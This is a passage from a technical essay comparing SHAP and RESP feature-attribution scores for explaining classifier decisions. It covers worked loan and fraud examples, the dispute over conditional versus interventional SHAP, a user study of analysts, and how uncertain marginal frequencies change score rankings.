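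The regression needs a value v(S) for each sampled set, and that value depends on the distribution. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define v(S) as a conditional average, as Bertossi and colleagues do, but they assume that the features are independent when they estimate it. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* explains that, in practice, KernelSHAP copies the absent values from random rows of the training data, which makes it interventional SHAP. The SHAP library's documentation describes the same replacement, using a "background dataset" that the user supplies. This can be the whole training set, a summary of it or a single reference row.

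Bertossi and colleagues don't state which background data they used, but none of these options requires matching rows. KernelSHAP gets a label from the classifier for every mixture of the applicant's values and a background row's values, so its high levels don't become zero for lack of data. If the background has the same frequencies as the data behind RESP, KernelSHAP's top level contains the same COUNTER scores that RESP uses, divided by 23.

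KernelSHAP removed the defect that Bertossi and colleagues blamed, but the feature still rarely came first. This is evidence against their conjecture, at least in the simple form that sparse data caused the low rank. It doesn't refute the conjecture, because they had more sophisticated distributions in mind, and a single reference row would be much cruder. KernelSHAP also keeps the dependence among the absent features.

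The difference may lie in the scores themselves. Suppose a bank refuses clients with high debt who also have either a recent inquiry or a low income. The features are independent. Half of all clients have high debt, 40% have a recent inquiry and half have a low income. A client with high debt, a recent inquiry and a good income applies, and the bank refuses her. Both scores use the product distribution:

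| | High debt | Recent inquiry | Good income |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESP | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.10 |

RESP ranks the inquiry first, because a redraw removes it 60% of the time and the client's good income then gets her the loan. SHAP also averages over cases in which her income is unknown. In many of these, her income would be low and the bank would refuse her with or without the inquiry, so SHAP gives the inquiry less weight. RESP and SHAP can therefore rank different features first even with the same distribution. The published charts don't show whether this happened with the FICO applicants, but it would explain why KernelSHAP's results agreed with SHAP's.

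### Card fraud and the number of buckets

The second dataset, from the data-science website Kaggle, contains card transactions with 30 features. Only 492 of the transactions are fraudulent. Bertossi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate transactions and tested it on 28,481 others, a tenth of the dataset. The model flagged 846 of these as fraudulent. A random tenth would contain only about 49 frauds, so most of the decisions to be explained were probably false alarms.

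Almost every value in this dataset is unique, so SHAP can't tell the features apart and RESP has too many values to try. Bertossi and colleagues therefore sorted each feature's values into buckets with equal numbers of transactions and used the average value in each bucket. The table gives the running times for all 846 transactions on an ordinary desktop computer. The second column is the 28,481 test transactions divided by the number of buckets, and a dash means the paper gives no time.

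| Buckets per feature | Transactions per bucket | RESP | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,848 | Under 4 minutes | – |
| 100 | 285 | – | Stopped after 24 hours |
| 500 | 57 | About 11 hours | Over 16 hours |
| 8,000 | 4 | – | 17 minutes |

More buckets slow RESP down, because a contingency set of one feature requires trying every pair of values. With 30 features, this takes 87,000 classifier calls per transaction for 10 buckets and about 218 million for 500. But more buckets speed up SHAP's pruned search, which usually stops after one or two features when there are four transactions per bucket.

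The number of buckets also affects the explanations, but RESP's most frequent top features hardly changed between 10 and 500 buckets. We should expect this from a logistic regression on the product distribution. As one feature increases, the risk moves in only one direction, so COUNTER is the share of transactions on the other side of a threshold. With k equal buckets, rounding the redrawn feature can change that share by at most 1/k. Rounding the transaction's other values can also shift the threshold, but usually not by much.

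As the number of buckets grew, SHAP's top ranks spread more evenly over the features, which is expected as the scores approach equality. Bertossi and colleagues saw this as a failure to explain. With the FICO data, however, they praised RESP for the diversity of its top features, assuming that all features are relevant. Diversity alone is not a sign of quality, because a score that has lost all information about the model can also be diverse.

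They conclude that RESP is robust to bucketing and that SHAP involves a trade-off. The mechanism makes this plausible, but they tested the two scores over ranges that overlap only at 500 buckets. RESP's range ended there, and the SHAP computation could not finish with 100. They also compared how often each feature ranked first across all transactions. Those frequencies could stay the same even if the explanations of individual transactions changed.

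With 500 buckets, features V4 and V14 often rank first under both SHAP and RESP. V17 is the third most frequent top feature under SHAP but rarely ranks first under RESP. RESP's top feature is among SHAP's top four for 75.4% of transactions, and SHAP's top feature is among RESP's top four for 67.4%. If the rankings were unrelated, each figure would be about 13%.

The paper gives two incompatible accounts of how much the top-four sets overlap. In the main text, which Bertossi and colleagues repeat in the published workshop version, the sets share at least two features for 85% of transactions, and the average Jaccard coefficient is 0.22. Two common features give a coefficient of at least 1/3, so those transactions alone would bring the average to at least 0.28. In the appendix, the sets share one or two features for 84% of transactions and none for 10.5%. These figures fit an average of 0.22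 if the sets share one feature for about half of all transactions and two for about a third. The appendix is therefore probably right, and "at least two" in the main text seems to be a mistake for "one or two".

### Separating the score from the distribution

In both studies, every comparison between RESP and SHAP changes the score and the distribution together. Bertossi and colleagues acknowledge that either could explain the limited overlap, but their design can't separate the two. The ten-row example shows what such a comparison can hide. For the model L = A and the entity (1,1), the four combinations are:

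| | Empirical distribution | Product distribution |
|---|---|---|
| RESP | A: 0.20, B: 0 | A: 0.50, B: 0 |
| SHAP | A: 0.35, B: 0.15 | A: 0.50, B: 0 |

The 2020 design compares the upper right cell with the lower left one. In this example, SHAP and RESP give identical scores on the product distribution, so the whole difference between those two cells comes from the distribution. Someone who saw only those cells might conclude that SHAP credits unused features and RESP doesn't. In the example with debt and inquiries, the difference came entirely from the choice of score, since both scores used the product distribution.

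To separate the effect of the score from that of the distribution, one could explain the same refused applicants with RESP on the product distribution, SHAP on the product distribution, and conditional SHAP on the dataset. The first two runs differ only in the score, and the last two only in the distribution. RESP on the dataset would add little, because Theorem 5.2 and the limit on contingency sets would leave many applicants without a score. A fourth run, with interventional SHAP on the dataset, would show how much of the distribution's effect comes from conditioning on the known features.

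The 2020 paper ruled out SHAP on the product distribution, but estimates are enough for a ranking. Sampling takes at most about 3.1 million classifier calls to estimate all 23 of one applicant's scores to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. A random hundred applicants would take about 310 million, which is manageable for a model this small. KernelSHAP could do the fourth run, but the current version of the library keeps only ten features per explanation by default, and anyone comparing full rankings would have to turn off that limit.

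In a small comparison, Lackner computed SHAP and RESP scores under all three of his distributions for the blood donors and for the loan applicants with 9 features. Savings, checking account and loan duration had the highest average SHAP scores for the loan applicants. The same three features could reverse almost every refusal alone.

He also measured how similarly two scores rank sets of features: COUNTER with several features redrawn at once, and SHAP with several features treated as one. The table shows the average correlation between the two rankings when both scores use the same distribution.

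| | Uniform | Product | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicants, 9 features | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Blood donors | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Lackner attributes the low values for the blood donors to ties, because the COUNTER-type score was 0 for most sets. Among the loan applicants, the agreement is high and hardly depends on the distribution. Some of this agreement may be automatic, since larger sets tend to score higher on both measures, and the result concerns COUNTER without contingency sets. Still, it suggests that a causal score and SHAP can agree closely when they share a distribution, which would make the use of different distributions a more likely reason for the low overlap in 2020. Testing this would require correlating one score under the product distribution with the other under the empirical one, and Lackner's table does not include that pairing.

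## What each distribution makes an explanation mean

Suppose a bank's classifier uses the length of a client's credit history and ignores age. An employee who learns that an applicant is young will still think a refusal more likely, because young clients tend to have short histories. But if she changes the age on the application and reruns the classifier, the label stays the same. Conditional SHAP on dependent data measures what an observer learns about the output from a feature's value. Interventional SHAP, SHAP on the product distribution, and RESP (as Bertossi and colleagues compute it) all measure how replacing the value changes the output.

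A client may reasonably want to know either of these things about a refusal, but a list of scores doesn't show which one the bank computed. The top-scoring feature may have affected the decision, or it may only tend to occur with something that did.

### Credit for unused features

In the ten-row example, the unused feature B gets a SHAP score of 0.15 on the empirical distribution and 0 on the product distribution. Let p be the share of all clients who have A = 1, and q the share among clients who have B = 1. For the model L = A and the entity (1,1), conditional SHAP gives

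$$\mathrm{SHAP}(B) = \frac{q - p}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{SHAP}(A) = 1 - \frac{p + q}{2}$$

B's score is half the amount by which knowing B = 1 raises the probability of a refusal, here from 0.5 to 0.8. It would be negative if clients with B = 1 had A = 1 less often than other clients, and it is zero only if A = 1 is equally common in both groups. Replacing values always gives an unused feature a score of zero. The output is the same for every value of B, so adding B to a set of known features never changes the average.

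Sundararajan and Najmi give a more extreme example. A model takes two numbers, x and y, and returns y². Nearly all entities are (1,1) or (1,2), in equal numbers, and a tiny fraction are (5,5). The output for (5,5) is 25 and the average output is about 2.5, so SHAP divides the difference of 22.5 between x and y. Conditional SHAP gives each 11.25, even though the model ignores x, because knowing either value is enough to identify the rare entity. SHAP computed by replacing values gives all 22.5 to y.

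If the analyst had left x out of the list of features, y's conditional SHAP score would also have been 22.5. The score of a feature that the model uses therefore depends on which unused columns are in the table. Sundararajan and Najmi present a related problem as a failure of additivity. They score the model y² on y alone and a second model, which returns x, on x alone. The feature y gets 22.5 from the first model and nothing from the second, but only 13.25 when they score the sum of the two models on both features.

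The discrepancy comes from changing the list of features between calculations. With both features listed throughout, y gets 11.25 from the model y² and 2 from the model that returns x, for a total of 13.25. Anyone who explains an ensemble by adding up its trees' scores should therefore list the same features for every tree, even features that the tree never tests.

Unused features also received credit in Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes data. Their linear model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, but conditional SHAP also gave non-zero scores to the other seven features. Replacing values with those of a baseline patient gave all seven a score of zero. These results don't show how much of the credit came from dependence between features, because conditional SHAP can also credit a feature whose nearly unique value identifies the patient.

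### Without the two odd rows

Deleting the two rows where A and B differ leaves eight of the table's ten clients, four with (1,1) and four with (0,0). Each feature's value now determines the other's, so conditional SHAP gives A and B 0.25 each. COUNTER for A, the only feature the model uses, falls to 0 because every client with B = 1 also has A = 1.

RESP still gives A a nonzero score on the same eight rows, using B as a contingency. Setting B to 0 leaves the label at 1, and every row with B = 0 has A = 0, so A scores (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. This calculation requires the classifier's label for (1,0), a combination that no longer occurs in the data. The deletion changes nothing under the product distribution, where A scores 0.5 and B scores 0 with both SHAP and RESP.

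Conditional SHAP uses only the model's outputs for the rows in the dataset, so two models that agree on those rows get identical scores, even if they treat everyone else differently. In this example, A = 1 means a credit history of less than 20 years, and B = 1 means an age under 30. The table compares four models that all refuse the four (1,1) clients and approve the four (0,0) clients. Each cell gives a refused client's scores for short credit history and young age, in that order.

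| The model refuses clients with | Conditional SHAP, data | Interventional SHAP, data | SHAP, product | RESP, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short history | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0 |
| An age under 30 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.50 | 0, 0.50 | 0, 0.50 |
| Both | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Either or both | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.25, 0.25 |

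A 50-year-old who has just moved to the country may well have a short credit history, though none of the eight clients is like this. The model that refuses all short histories would refuse her, while the model that requires both conditions to refuse would approve her. Conditional SHAP gives the two models the same scores, so its explanations don't show this difference. A larger dataset would eventually include some recent arrivals, and conditional SHAP would then give the two models different scores.

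The product distribution has the opposite problem. The model that refuses short histories and the model that refuses clients with either condition disagree only about people under 30 with a credit history of 20 years or more. No such people exist, so the two models make the same decision about every real applicant. Yet their SHAP scores on the product distribution are very different: 0.5 for credit history and 0 for age in the first model, and 0.125 for each in the second.

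Interventional SHAP on the eight rows is less sensitive to the missing combinations. When no feature values are known, it averages the labels of real clients. All four models refuse half of these clients, so the scores always add up to 0.5. On the product distribution, the labels of combinations that no client has can change both the total and how it is divided among the features.

### Impossible inputs

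A dataset gives probability zero both to entities that could exist but are missing from it and to entities that can't exist. The product distribution covers the missing ones, such as the recent arrival, but it also includes impossible ones, such as 20-year-olds with 30 years of credit history. If 5% of a bank's clients are 20 years old and 20% have at least 30 years of credit history, then 1% of draws from the product distribution have this impossible combination.

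The share of impossible applications can be much higher in the explanation of a particular client. Suppose the bank refuses a 20-year-old who would have got the loan with a credit history of at least 30 years, but not with a shorter one. COUNTER on the product distribution keeps her age and redraws her credit history. The decision reverses in 20% of the draws, so her history scores 0.2. That whole score comes from impossible applications, because a 20-year-old can't have a 30-year credit history. The score correctly describes how the classifier responds to credit history, but if a model behaves oddly on impossible inputs, scores can be misleading for real ones.

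Impossible inputs are a more serious problem when the aim is to explain the world rather than a model. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, estimate interventional SHAP for the true average outcome given a person's features. They have to assume that any mixture of two people's feature values could occur in the population, and note that this generally fails when mixing produces combinations outside the range of the data. A classifier returns a label for a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history, but no such clients exist, so they have no true repayment rate.

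### What the Luxembourg weight protects against

Weighting values by their frequency keeps an explanation from depending on a value that hardly anyone has. In the example of Alice, the small weight for Luxembourg keeps her birthplace from ranking high. Bertossi and colleagues justify that weight by citing customers who match her in everything except birthplace, and their definition of COUNTER averages over these same customers. Under the product distribution, however, the weight is Luxembourg's share among all customers.

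The two weights can differ greatly. Suppose Alice works at the New York office of a Luxembourg bank. One in five of the people who otherwise match her were born in Luxembourg, so it's a reasonable comparison for her, but only one in 10,000 of all customers were born there. If Luxembourg is the only birthplace that would get her the loan, her birthplace scores 0.2 with the weights for people like her and 0.0001 with the weights for all customers.

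Population-wide weights can also be too high. If 1 client in 200 is a surgeon, redrawing John's occupation makes him a surgeon once in 200 tries, although he has only a basic education and nobody with a basic education is a surgeon. The product distribution gives little weight to values that are rare among all clients, but it can give too much to values that are rare or impossible for people like the applicant. The narrower weights would avoid this, but they require enough people who match the applicant on everything else, and Theorem 5.2 shows that datasets seldom have them.

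Frequency is also a poor guide to what a person could change. Alice can't change where she was born, whether 1 customer in 10,000 or 1 in 5 comes from Luxembourg. The weights from either distribution describe how typical a comparison is.

### The dispute over conditioning

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued in 2020 for replacing values without conditioning. As Whitehouse and colleagues summarize the argument, averaging this way amounts to setting the known features by hand, which is an intervention in Judea Pearl's account of causation. The argument is strong for a computer program because the label depends only on the entries in the application, so changing one entry and leaving the rest alone shows how that entry affects the label. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, the developers of SHAP later adopted this version because of its causal interpretation.

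*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) disputes the causal reading, objecting that interventional SHAP matches Pearl's calculus only if no feature has causes of its own. It presents a method for estimating how the real outcome would change if someone changed a feature in the world. Suppose that more education raises income and that the classifier uses only income. Changing the education entry on an application doesn't affect the label, but a client who actually gets a degree may earn more and then get the loan.

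The objection is right about the degree, but it doesn't refute the claim about the application form. Interventional SHAP describes the effect of changing the classifier's input, and it misleads only a reader who thinks it describes the effect of changing something in the client's life. Conditional SHAP doesn't solve this problem, because it would give education some credit but would give the same kind of credit to a feature that is merely correlated with a high income, such as an expensive address.

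Aas, Jullum and Løland, and separately Frye and co-authors, favour conditioning. Conditioning fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones, so the scores depend on how the model treats inputs that resemble the data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* adds that replacing values without conditioning runs the model on inputs far from the data and can inflate the apparent importance of correlated features. One objection is that conditioning credits features the model doesn't use, which looks like a mistake about the model.

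People who favour conditioning can answer that B deserves the credit because it helps an observer predict the label. The Shapley axioms can't settle the question. Researchers often support SHAP by citing the axiom that a player who never adds anything gets nothing. But as Sundararajan and Najmi point out, this axiom applies to the averages v(S), not to the model itself. In conditional SHAP, a feature adds nothing only if its value gives no information about the output, whatever else is known. B's score of 0.15 therefore satisfies the axiom even though the model never uses B.

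*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* treats the choice as unsettled and says that the two versions measure different quantities. It recommends conditioning to find which features carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data. Its abstract nevertheless says that sampling without conditioning misattributes importance, which is true only if the goal is to measure that information.

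In 2020 Hugh Chen and co-authors described the choice as one between being true to the model and being true to the data, and argued that it should depend on the purpose. This seems right, since most of the disagreement disappears once both sides state what they want to know. But an analyst who wants to describe the model still has to decide how much weight to give impossible inputs, and one who wants to describe the data still needs enough matching rows. Sarpong and Commey hold that every attribution method makes assumptions and that people who publish scores should report theirs. For SHAP and RESP, that means reporting the distribution and whether the absent values were conditioned on the known ones.

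### A user study and two findings of agreement

A definition could suit its purpose and still be useless to the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, most of whose authors work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested eight versions of SHAP on 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts. In 3,735 reviews across five datasets, they judged whether a case was risky, rated their confidence, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. Each explanation showed the four features with the largest scores. Some cases had no explanation, for comparison.

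The table shows odds ratios for three of the eight versions. A value above 1 means higher odds than with the average explanation in the clarity column, and higher odds than with no explanation in the other two columns.

| Version of SHAP | Rated clear | Higher confidence | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product distribution | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Interventional | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

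Only two of these figures differ from 1 by more than chance would easily explain: 1.52 for the clarity of the product version and 1.58 for confidence with the conditional version. The product version had the highest clarity rating of all eight, but the average it exceeded includes some very unpopular versions, such as one that sets absent features to zero (odds ratio 0.57). A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance could well explain the gaps between 1.52 and the other two clarity ratings.

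No version made the participants more accurate, so conditional SHAP raised their confidence without improving their decisions. The study describes this as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. This is a practical reason to be cautious with conditional explanations, but it doesn't show that they describe the wrong thing. The participants judged cases rather than claims about how the classifier works, and a reader can find an explanation clear while misunderstanding what it measures.

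The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because participants saw a less accurate approximation of conditional SHAP than of the other two versions. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained a neural network to predict each version's scores. Its top feature matched that of a slower, more accurate calculation 82% of the time for the product version, 80% for the interventional version and 63% for the conditional version.

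In the same study, the product and interventional versions ranked features similarly, while the conditional version ranked them differently. The noisier predictions may account for some of that difference. The similarity between the product and interventional rankings suggests that, for data like these, preserving the dependence among absent features matters less than whether their values are drawn given the known ones.

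Flaxman and colleagues reported even more agreement, with all the SHAP variants they tested behaving alike on their benchmarks. But those benchmarks test something different, using simulated data to compare each feature's SHAP importance with the effect that changing the feature would have on the real outcome. The correlation between the two was 0.34 to 0.64 across eight settings, and the feature's plain correlation with the outcome matched that effect at least as well in every setting.

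Variants that are about equally poor guides to causal effects can still give the same client different explanations. The benchmarks also score each feature once for a whole dataset, while a refused applicant gets scores for her own case. The finding suggests that the choice of variant will often matter little for an overall ranking of features, but it doesn't justify ignoring the choice for an individual. In the eight-row example, when the classifier refuses all applicants with short histories and ignores age, conditional SHAP gives a young age half the credit and interventional SHAP gives it none.

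### An applicant, an auditor and a developer

An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her needs scores based on replacing values. Conditional SHAP could tell her that her age counted against her when the classifier never used it. It can even reverse the sign of an effect. Sundararajan and Najmi's example is a model that returns 100x + y, where x and y are each 0 or 1, and the combinations (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) are equally common. Let the output be a credit score, with higher values better. The scores for y are:

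| Client | Conditional SHAP of y | SHAP of y, product |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 1 | −7.9 | 0.33 |
| x = 1, y = 0 | 16.1 | −0.67 |

Having y = 1 always adds a point. But every client with y = 0 has x = 1, which adds 100 points, so an observer who learns that y = 0 expects a higher total. A client with y = 1 who took the conditional score as advice would try to change y to 0, which would lose them a point.

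Replacing values doesn't always produce good advice either. The 20-year-old with the short credit history can't acquire 30 years of history, so a score based on that change doesn't help her. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing a refused applicant with a reference person who has the same unchangeable values, such as age. Those features then score zero, and the scores go to features the applicant could change, such as not having a high-school diploma. The bank would still have to check that the comparison describes a possible client, and predicting how a diploma would affect her income requires causal knowledge that neither distribution contains.

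An auditor who wants to know whether the classifier uses a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, should also replace values. An unused attribute will score zero for everyone, but a zero for one client doesn't prove that the attribute is unused. For example, in a linear model with independent features, a SHAP score is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the client's value and the average, so any client with the average value scores zero.

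Frequency weights can also hide what the auditor is looking for. Alice's birthplace scores only 0.0001 on the product distribution, although the classifier would reverse its decision for someone born in Luxembourg. Birthplace is therefore a poor explanation for Alice, but the reversal is an important finding for an audit. The auditor should look at the labels for each birthplace before they are weighted and averaged.

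Conditioning is useful for finding *proxies*, features that stand in for a protected attribute. Conditional SHAP can score an attribute that the classifier never receives, as long as the dataset records it. Suppose B = 1 in the ten-row table marks members of a protected group. B scores 0 when we replace values and 0.15 when we condition, so the classifier doesn't use membership, but its decisions are related to it. A simple comparison of refusal rates also shows this relation, since the bank refuses 80% of the group and 50% of all clients.

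The steps behind the SHAP score also suggest that A is the proxy, because learning B raises the expected label by 0.3 when nothing else is known but doesn't change it once A is known. An auditor who looked only at the conditional score could wrongly conclude that a classifier uses a feature it was required to ignore, which is the mistake Sundararajan and Najmi warn about.

On sparse data, B could also get credit just for identifying clients. The auditor can test for this by shuffling B's values across the rows and recomputing the score. Shuffling removes any real link between B and the other features, so if the score stays about as large, it probably comes from a lack of matching rows.

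A developer debugging a model wants to know which inputs it responds to, and replacing values is the natural choice. A typical bug is a *leak*, a column that contains the answer during training but won't be available when the model makes predictions. Flaxman and colleagues created one by adding a noisy copy of the outcome to data from a marketing experiment, which sent emails to randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited a website. A classifier trained on the table predicted visits almost perfectly, and SHAP ranked the leaked column first.

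That ranking is wrong as an account of causes, because changing the column wouldn't make anyone visit the website, though Flaxman and colleagues' causal method also gave the column a large effect. It is still the right result for the developer, because it identifies the column that the classifier depends on. The test used the version of TreeSHAP that follows the tree's own branches, but a leak this strong should rank high under any SHAP variant.

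For subtler bugs, the developer should record the mixed inputs that contributed most to a surprising score and check whether those inputs could occur. If the model refuses a 50-year-old only because she has just moved to the country, it may need retraining. A strange label for a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history matters only if the bank's software would accept such an application.

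## How scores change when the marginals are uncertain

An analyst who uses a product distribution still has to estimate its marginals, and errors in those estimates carry over into the scores. If 30% of a random sample of 1,000 customers have no recent credit inquiries, the share among all customers could easily be 28% or 32%. Next year's applicants may also differ from last year's.

In *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024) examine how much a SHAP score can vary across all product distributions whose marginals lie within given limits. Their features are binary, so a single number p_j, the probability that feature j is 1, describes each marginal.

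### The SHAP polynomial

Their example is a classifier with three features, x, y and z, that returns 1 if at most one of them is 1. We can think of the features as warning signs about a client and of the label 1 as approval, the reverse of the earlier convention. The client to explain has no warning signs and gets the loan. The score of z depends on how much learning z = 0 raises the expected label:

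| Already known | Rise from learning z = 0 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | p_z(p_x + p_y − 2p_x p_y) | 1/3 |
| x = 0 | p_y p_z | 1/6 |
| y = 0 | p_x p_z | 1/6 |
| x = 0 and y = 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Adding these up with their weights gives

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(z) = \frac{p_z\,(3p_x + 3p_y - 4p_x p_y)}{6}$$

The score of z grows with p_z because the absence of a warning sign is more informative about the decision when the sign is more common. With p_x = p_y = 1/2 and p_z = 3/4, z scores 0.25 and the other two score 0.19 each. If p_z falls to 1/4, z drops to 0.08 and the others to 0.15, so z goes from the highest score to the lowest even though the classifier and the client have not changed.

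The classifier treats its three features alike, so their scores can differ only because of the marginals. The score for z minus the score for x is p_y(p_z − p_x)/2, so z outranks x whenever z is the more common warning sign and p_y isn't zero.

Under a product distribution, the SHAP score of any classifier with binary features is a polynomial of this kind. The probability of an entity is a product with one factor per feature, either p_j or 1 − p_j, so no marginal is multiplied by itself. The averages v(S) are sums of such products, and the score is a weighted sum of those averages. So if all marginals but one are fixed, the score changes linearly with the remaining one.

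### SHAP intervals

Suppose each marginal has a lower and an upper limit. These limits define a box of possible distributions, and a feature's *SHAP interval* runs from its lowest to its highest SHAP score in that box.

The highest and lowest scores both occur at corners of the box, where every marginal is at one of its limits. When one marginal moves and the others stay fixed, the score changes linearly, so moving that marginal to one of its two limits will not lower the score. Repeating this for each marginal leads from any point in the box to a corner with a score at least as high. The same argument works for the lowest score.

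The right corner isn't always obvious. In the example, raising p_x raises the score of z if p_y is below 3/4 but lowers it if p_y is above 3/4. In one of the boxes that Cifuentes and colleagues use, p_y = 1, p_x is between 1/3 and 1/2, and p_z is between 1/3 and 2/3. The score of z in that box ranges from 0.14 to 0.30 and is highest where p_x is lowest.

The score intervals of two features can overlap even when their ranking is certain. For example, if p_x and p_y lie between 0.4 and 0.5, and p_z between 0.5 and 0.6, the score of x ranges from 0.127 to 0.175 and the score of z from 0.147 to 0.2. These intervals overlap, but z can never rank below x because p_z is never smaller than p_x. Whether two features can change places depends on the difference between their scores. That difference is also linear in each marginal, so checking the corners is enough.

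The corner argument should also work for features with more than two values, which Cifuentes and colleagues leave for later. The score is linear in any one feature's list of frequencies, so its extremes lie at corners of the set of allowed lists. However, that set can have many more than two corners per feature.

### The cost of finding the right corner

The number of corners in the box doubles with each feature, from 256 for eight features to more than a billion for 30. For decision trees, computing an exact SHAP score at any one corner takes polynomial time, but Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether the highest score in the box reaches a given value is NP-complete.

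The proof uses vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether k cameras placed at the junctions of a road network are enough for every road to have one at an end. Each junction becomes a feature whose marginal can be anything from 0 to 1, and setting it to 0 places a camera there. Cifuentes and colleagues construct a tree for which each road with no camera at either end lowers the score by a lot and each camera lowers it by a little. The highest score reaches a certain threshold exactly when k cameras are enough.

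Similar results hold for other questions about the box, such as whether a score can be zero or change sign. Checking that one feature never ranks below another is also hard. An unused feature always scores 0 on a product distribution, so checking whether another feature can rank below it is the same as checking whether that feature's score can be negative.

The proof needs marginals that can be anything from 0 to 1, but a bank with a reasonable dataset can narrow them to a much smaller range. When the box is narrow, a simple approximation should usually be good enough. It starts with the score at the centre of the box, moves one marginal at a time to each of its limits, and adds up the resulting changes. With 30 features, this takes 61 SHAP computations for each feature scored. In the three-feature example, with every marginal between 0.4 and 0.6, it gives an interval of 0.117 to 0.217 for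 z, compared with an exact interval of 0.117 to 0.216. The approximation gets worse as the box widens because it ignores the products of two or more changes.

### The California Housing experiment

Cifuentes and colleagues computed SHAP intervals on a dataset of 20,640 California housing records. They turned eight features and the house value to be predicted into yes-or-no values, mostly by asking whether a number was above its average. A decision tree trained on 70% of the data was right 80% of the time.

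To simulate uncertainty, they drew five random samples of the same size and calculated each feature's marginal in each. The box extended one standard deviation on either side of the median of the five values. They then scored 20 randomly chosen entities at all 256 corners of the box. They repeated this procedure for sample sizes from 0.1% to 50% of the data.

For one entity, proximity to the ocean and median income were always the two highest-scoring features. With samples of 0.4%, or about 80 records, income scored higher than proximity to the ocean at only 4 of the 256 corners. With samples of 6.4%, their score intervals no longer overlapped, and proximity to the ocean was certain to rank first. Lower in the ranking, the order of longitude and latitude was still uncertain, with latitude scoring lower than longitude at 179 corners.

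The complete ranking still depended on the distribution for 10 of the 20 entities when each sample contained 12.8% of the data. The order of the top three depended on it for 4 entities when each sample contained 6.4%.

A sample of 12.8% has about 2,600 records, so the standard deviation of a marginal is at most one percentage point. Errors this small can still alter half of the rankings, because a complete ranking of eight features changes whenever any two neighbours swap. Small errors mostly swap features whose scores were already close. The results for the top three features are more relevant and less affected.

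The experiment also counts a ranking as uncertain if it changes at even one corner of the box, where all eight marginals are off by a full standard deviation. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, the chance that all eight are at least that large is about 1 in 10,000. But any single marginal may well lie outside its limits. The box is therefore useful for testing how sensitive a ranking is, but it doesn't give the probability that the ranking is wrong.

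It also leaves out the error that a product distribution introduces by treating features as independent. Cifuentes and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reason to expect independent features in this dataset. A larger sample makes the marginals more accurate but does not correct this error.

### RESP depends on one marginal

Cifuentes and colleagues leave the same analysis of RESP as an open problem. For binary features, the answer follows from Bertossi and colleagues' definitions, but this derivation is not a published result.

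In the three-feature example, no single change reverses the client's approval, so COUNTER is 0 for every feature. Setting x to 1 keeps the label at 1, and changing z to 1 as well then turns it to 0. With {x} as the contingency set, a redraw of z reverses the decision with probability p_z, and dividing by 1 + 1 gives

$$\mathrm{RESP}(z) = \frac{p_z}{2}$$

The contingency set {y} gives the same result. The marginals of x and y don't appear in the formula, because RESP sets contingency values instead of drawing them. With p_x = p_y = 1/2, the scores are:

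| | SHAP, p_z = 3/4 | SHAP, p_z = 1/4 | RESP, p_z = 3/4 | RESP, p_z = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y, each | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| z | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

The RESP ranking changes just as the SHAP ranking does, so using RESP doesn't protect against a badly estimated marginal. But a mistake in one feature's marginal changes only that feature's RESP score, whereas a mistake in p_z changes the SHAP scores of all three features.

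For any classifier with binary features and labels of 0 and 1, the RESP score of a feature whose value matters is

$$\mathrm{RESP}(e^*, F) = \frac{p(F \text{ takes its other value})}{1 + |\Gamma|}$$

where Γ is the smallest contingency set. This is Chockler and Halpern's responsibility multiplied by a frequency. If that frequency lies between 0.2 and 0.3 and Γ has one feature, the score lies between 0.1 and 0.15. The marginals in a box vary independently, so two features can change places whenever their RESP intervals overlap by more than a single point. With SHAP, an overlap was not enough to show this.

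The slow step is still the search for Γ, which is NP-hard in general. But the search doesn't depend on the exact frequencies, so one search is enough for the whole box. For a decision tree, it takes only polynomial time. For each pair of leaves with different labels that an entity could move between by changing F alone, the search counts how many other features of e* would have to change first, and it keeps the smallest count. RESP intervals are therefore easy to compute for the same trees for which SHAP intervals are hard to compute.

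The lower limits of the box matter when a contingency value is rare. Suppose that y is always 0 and x is 1 for one client in a million. Then SHAP(z) is p_x p_z/2, which is close to zero, while RESP(z) is still p_z/2. If the dataset contains no such client, no contingency is available and RESP(z) drops to 0. The lower limits should therefore stay above zero for every value that could occur, and the analyst has to decide which values those are.

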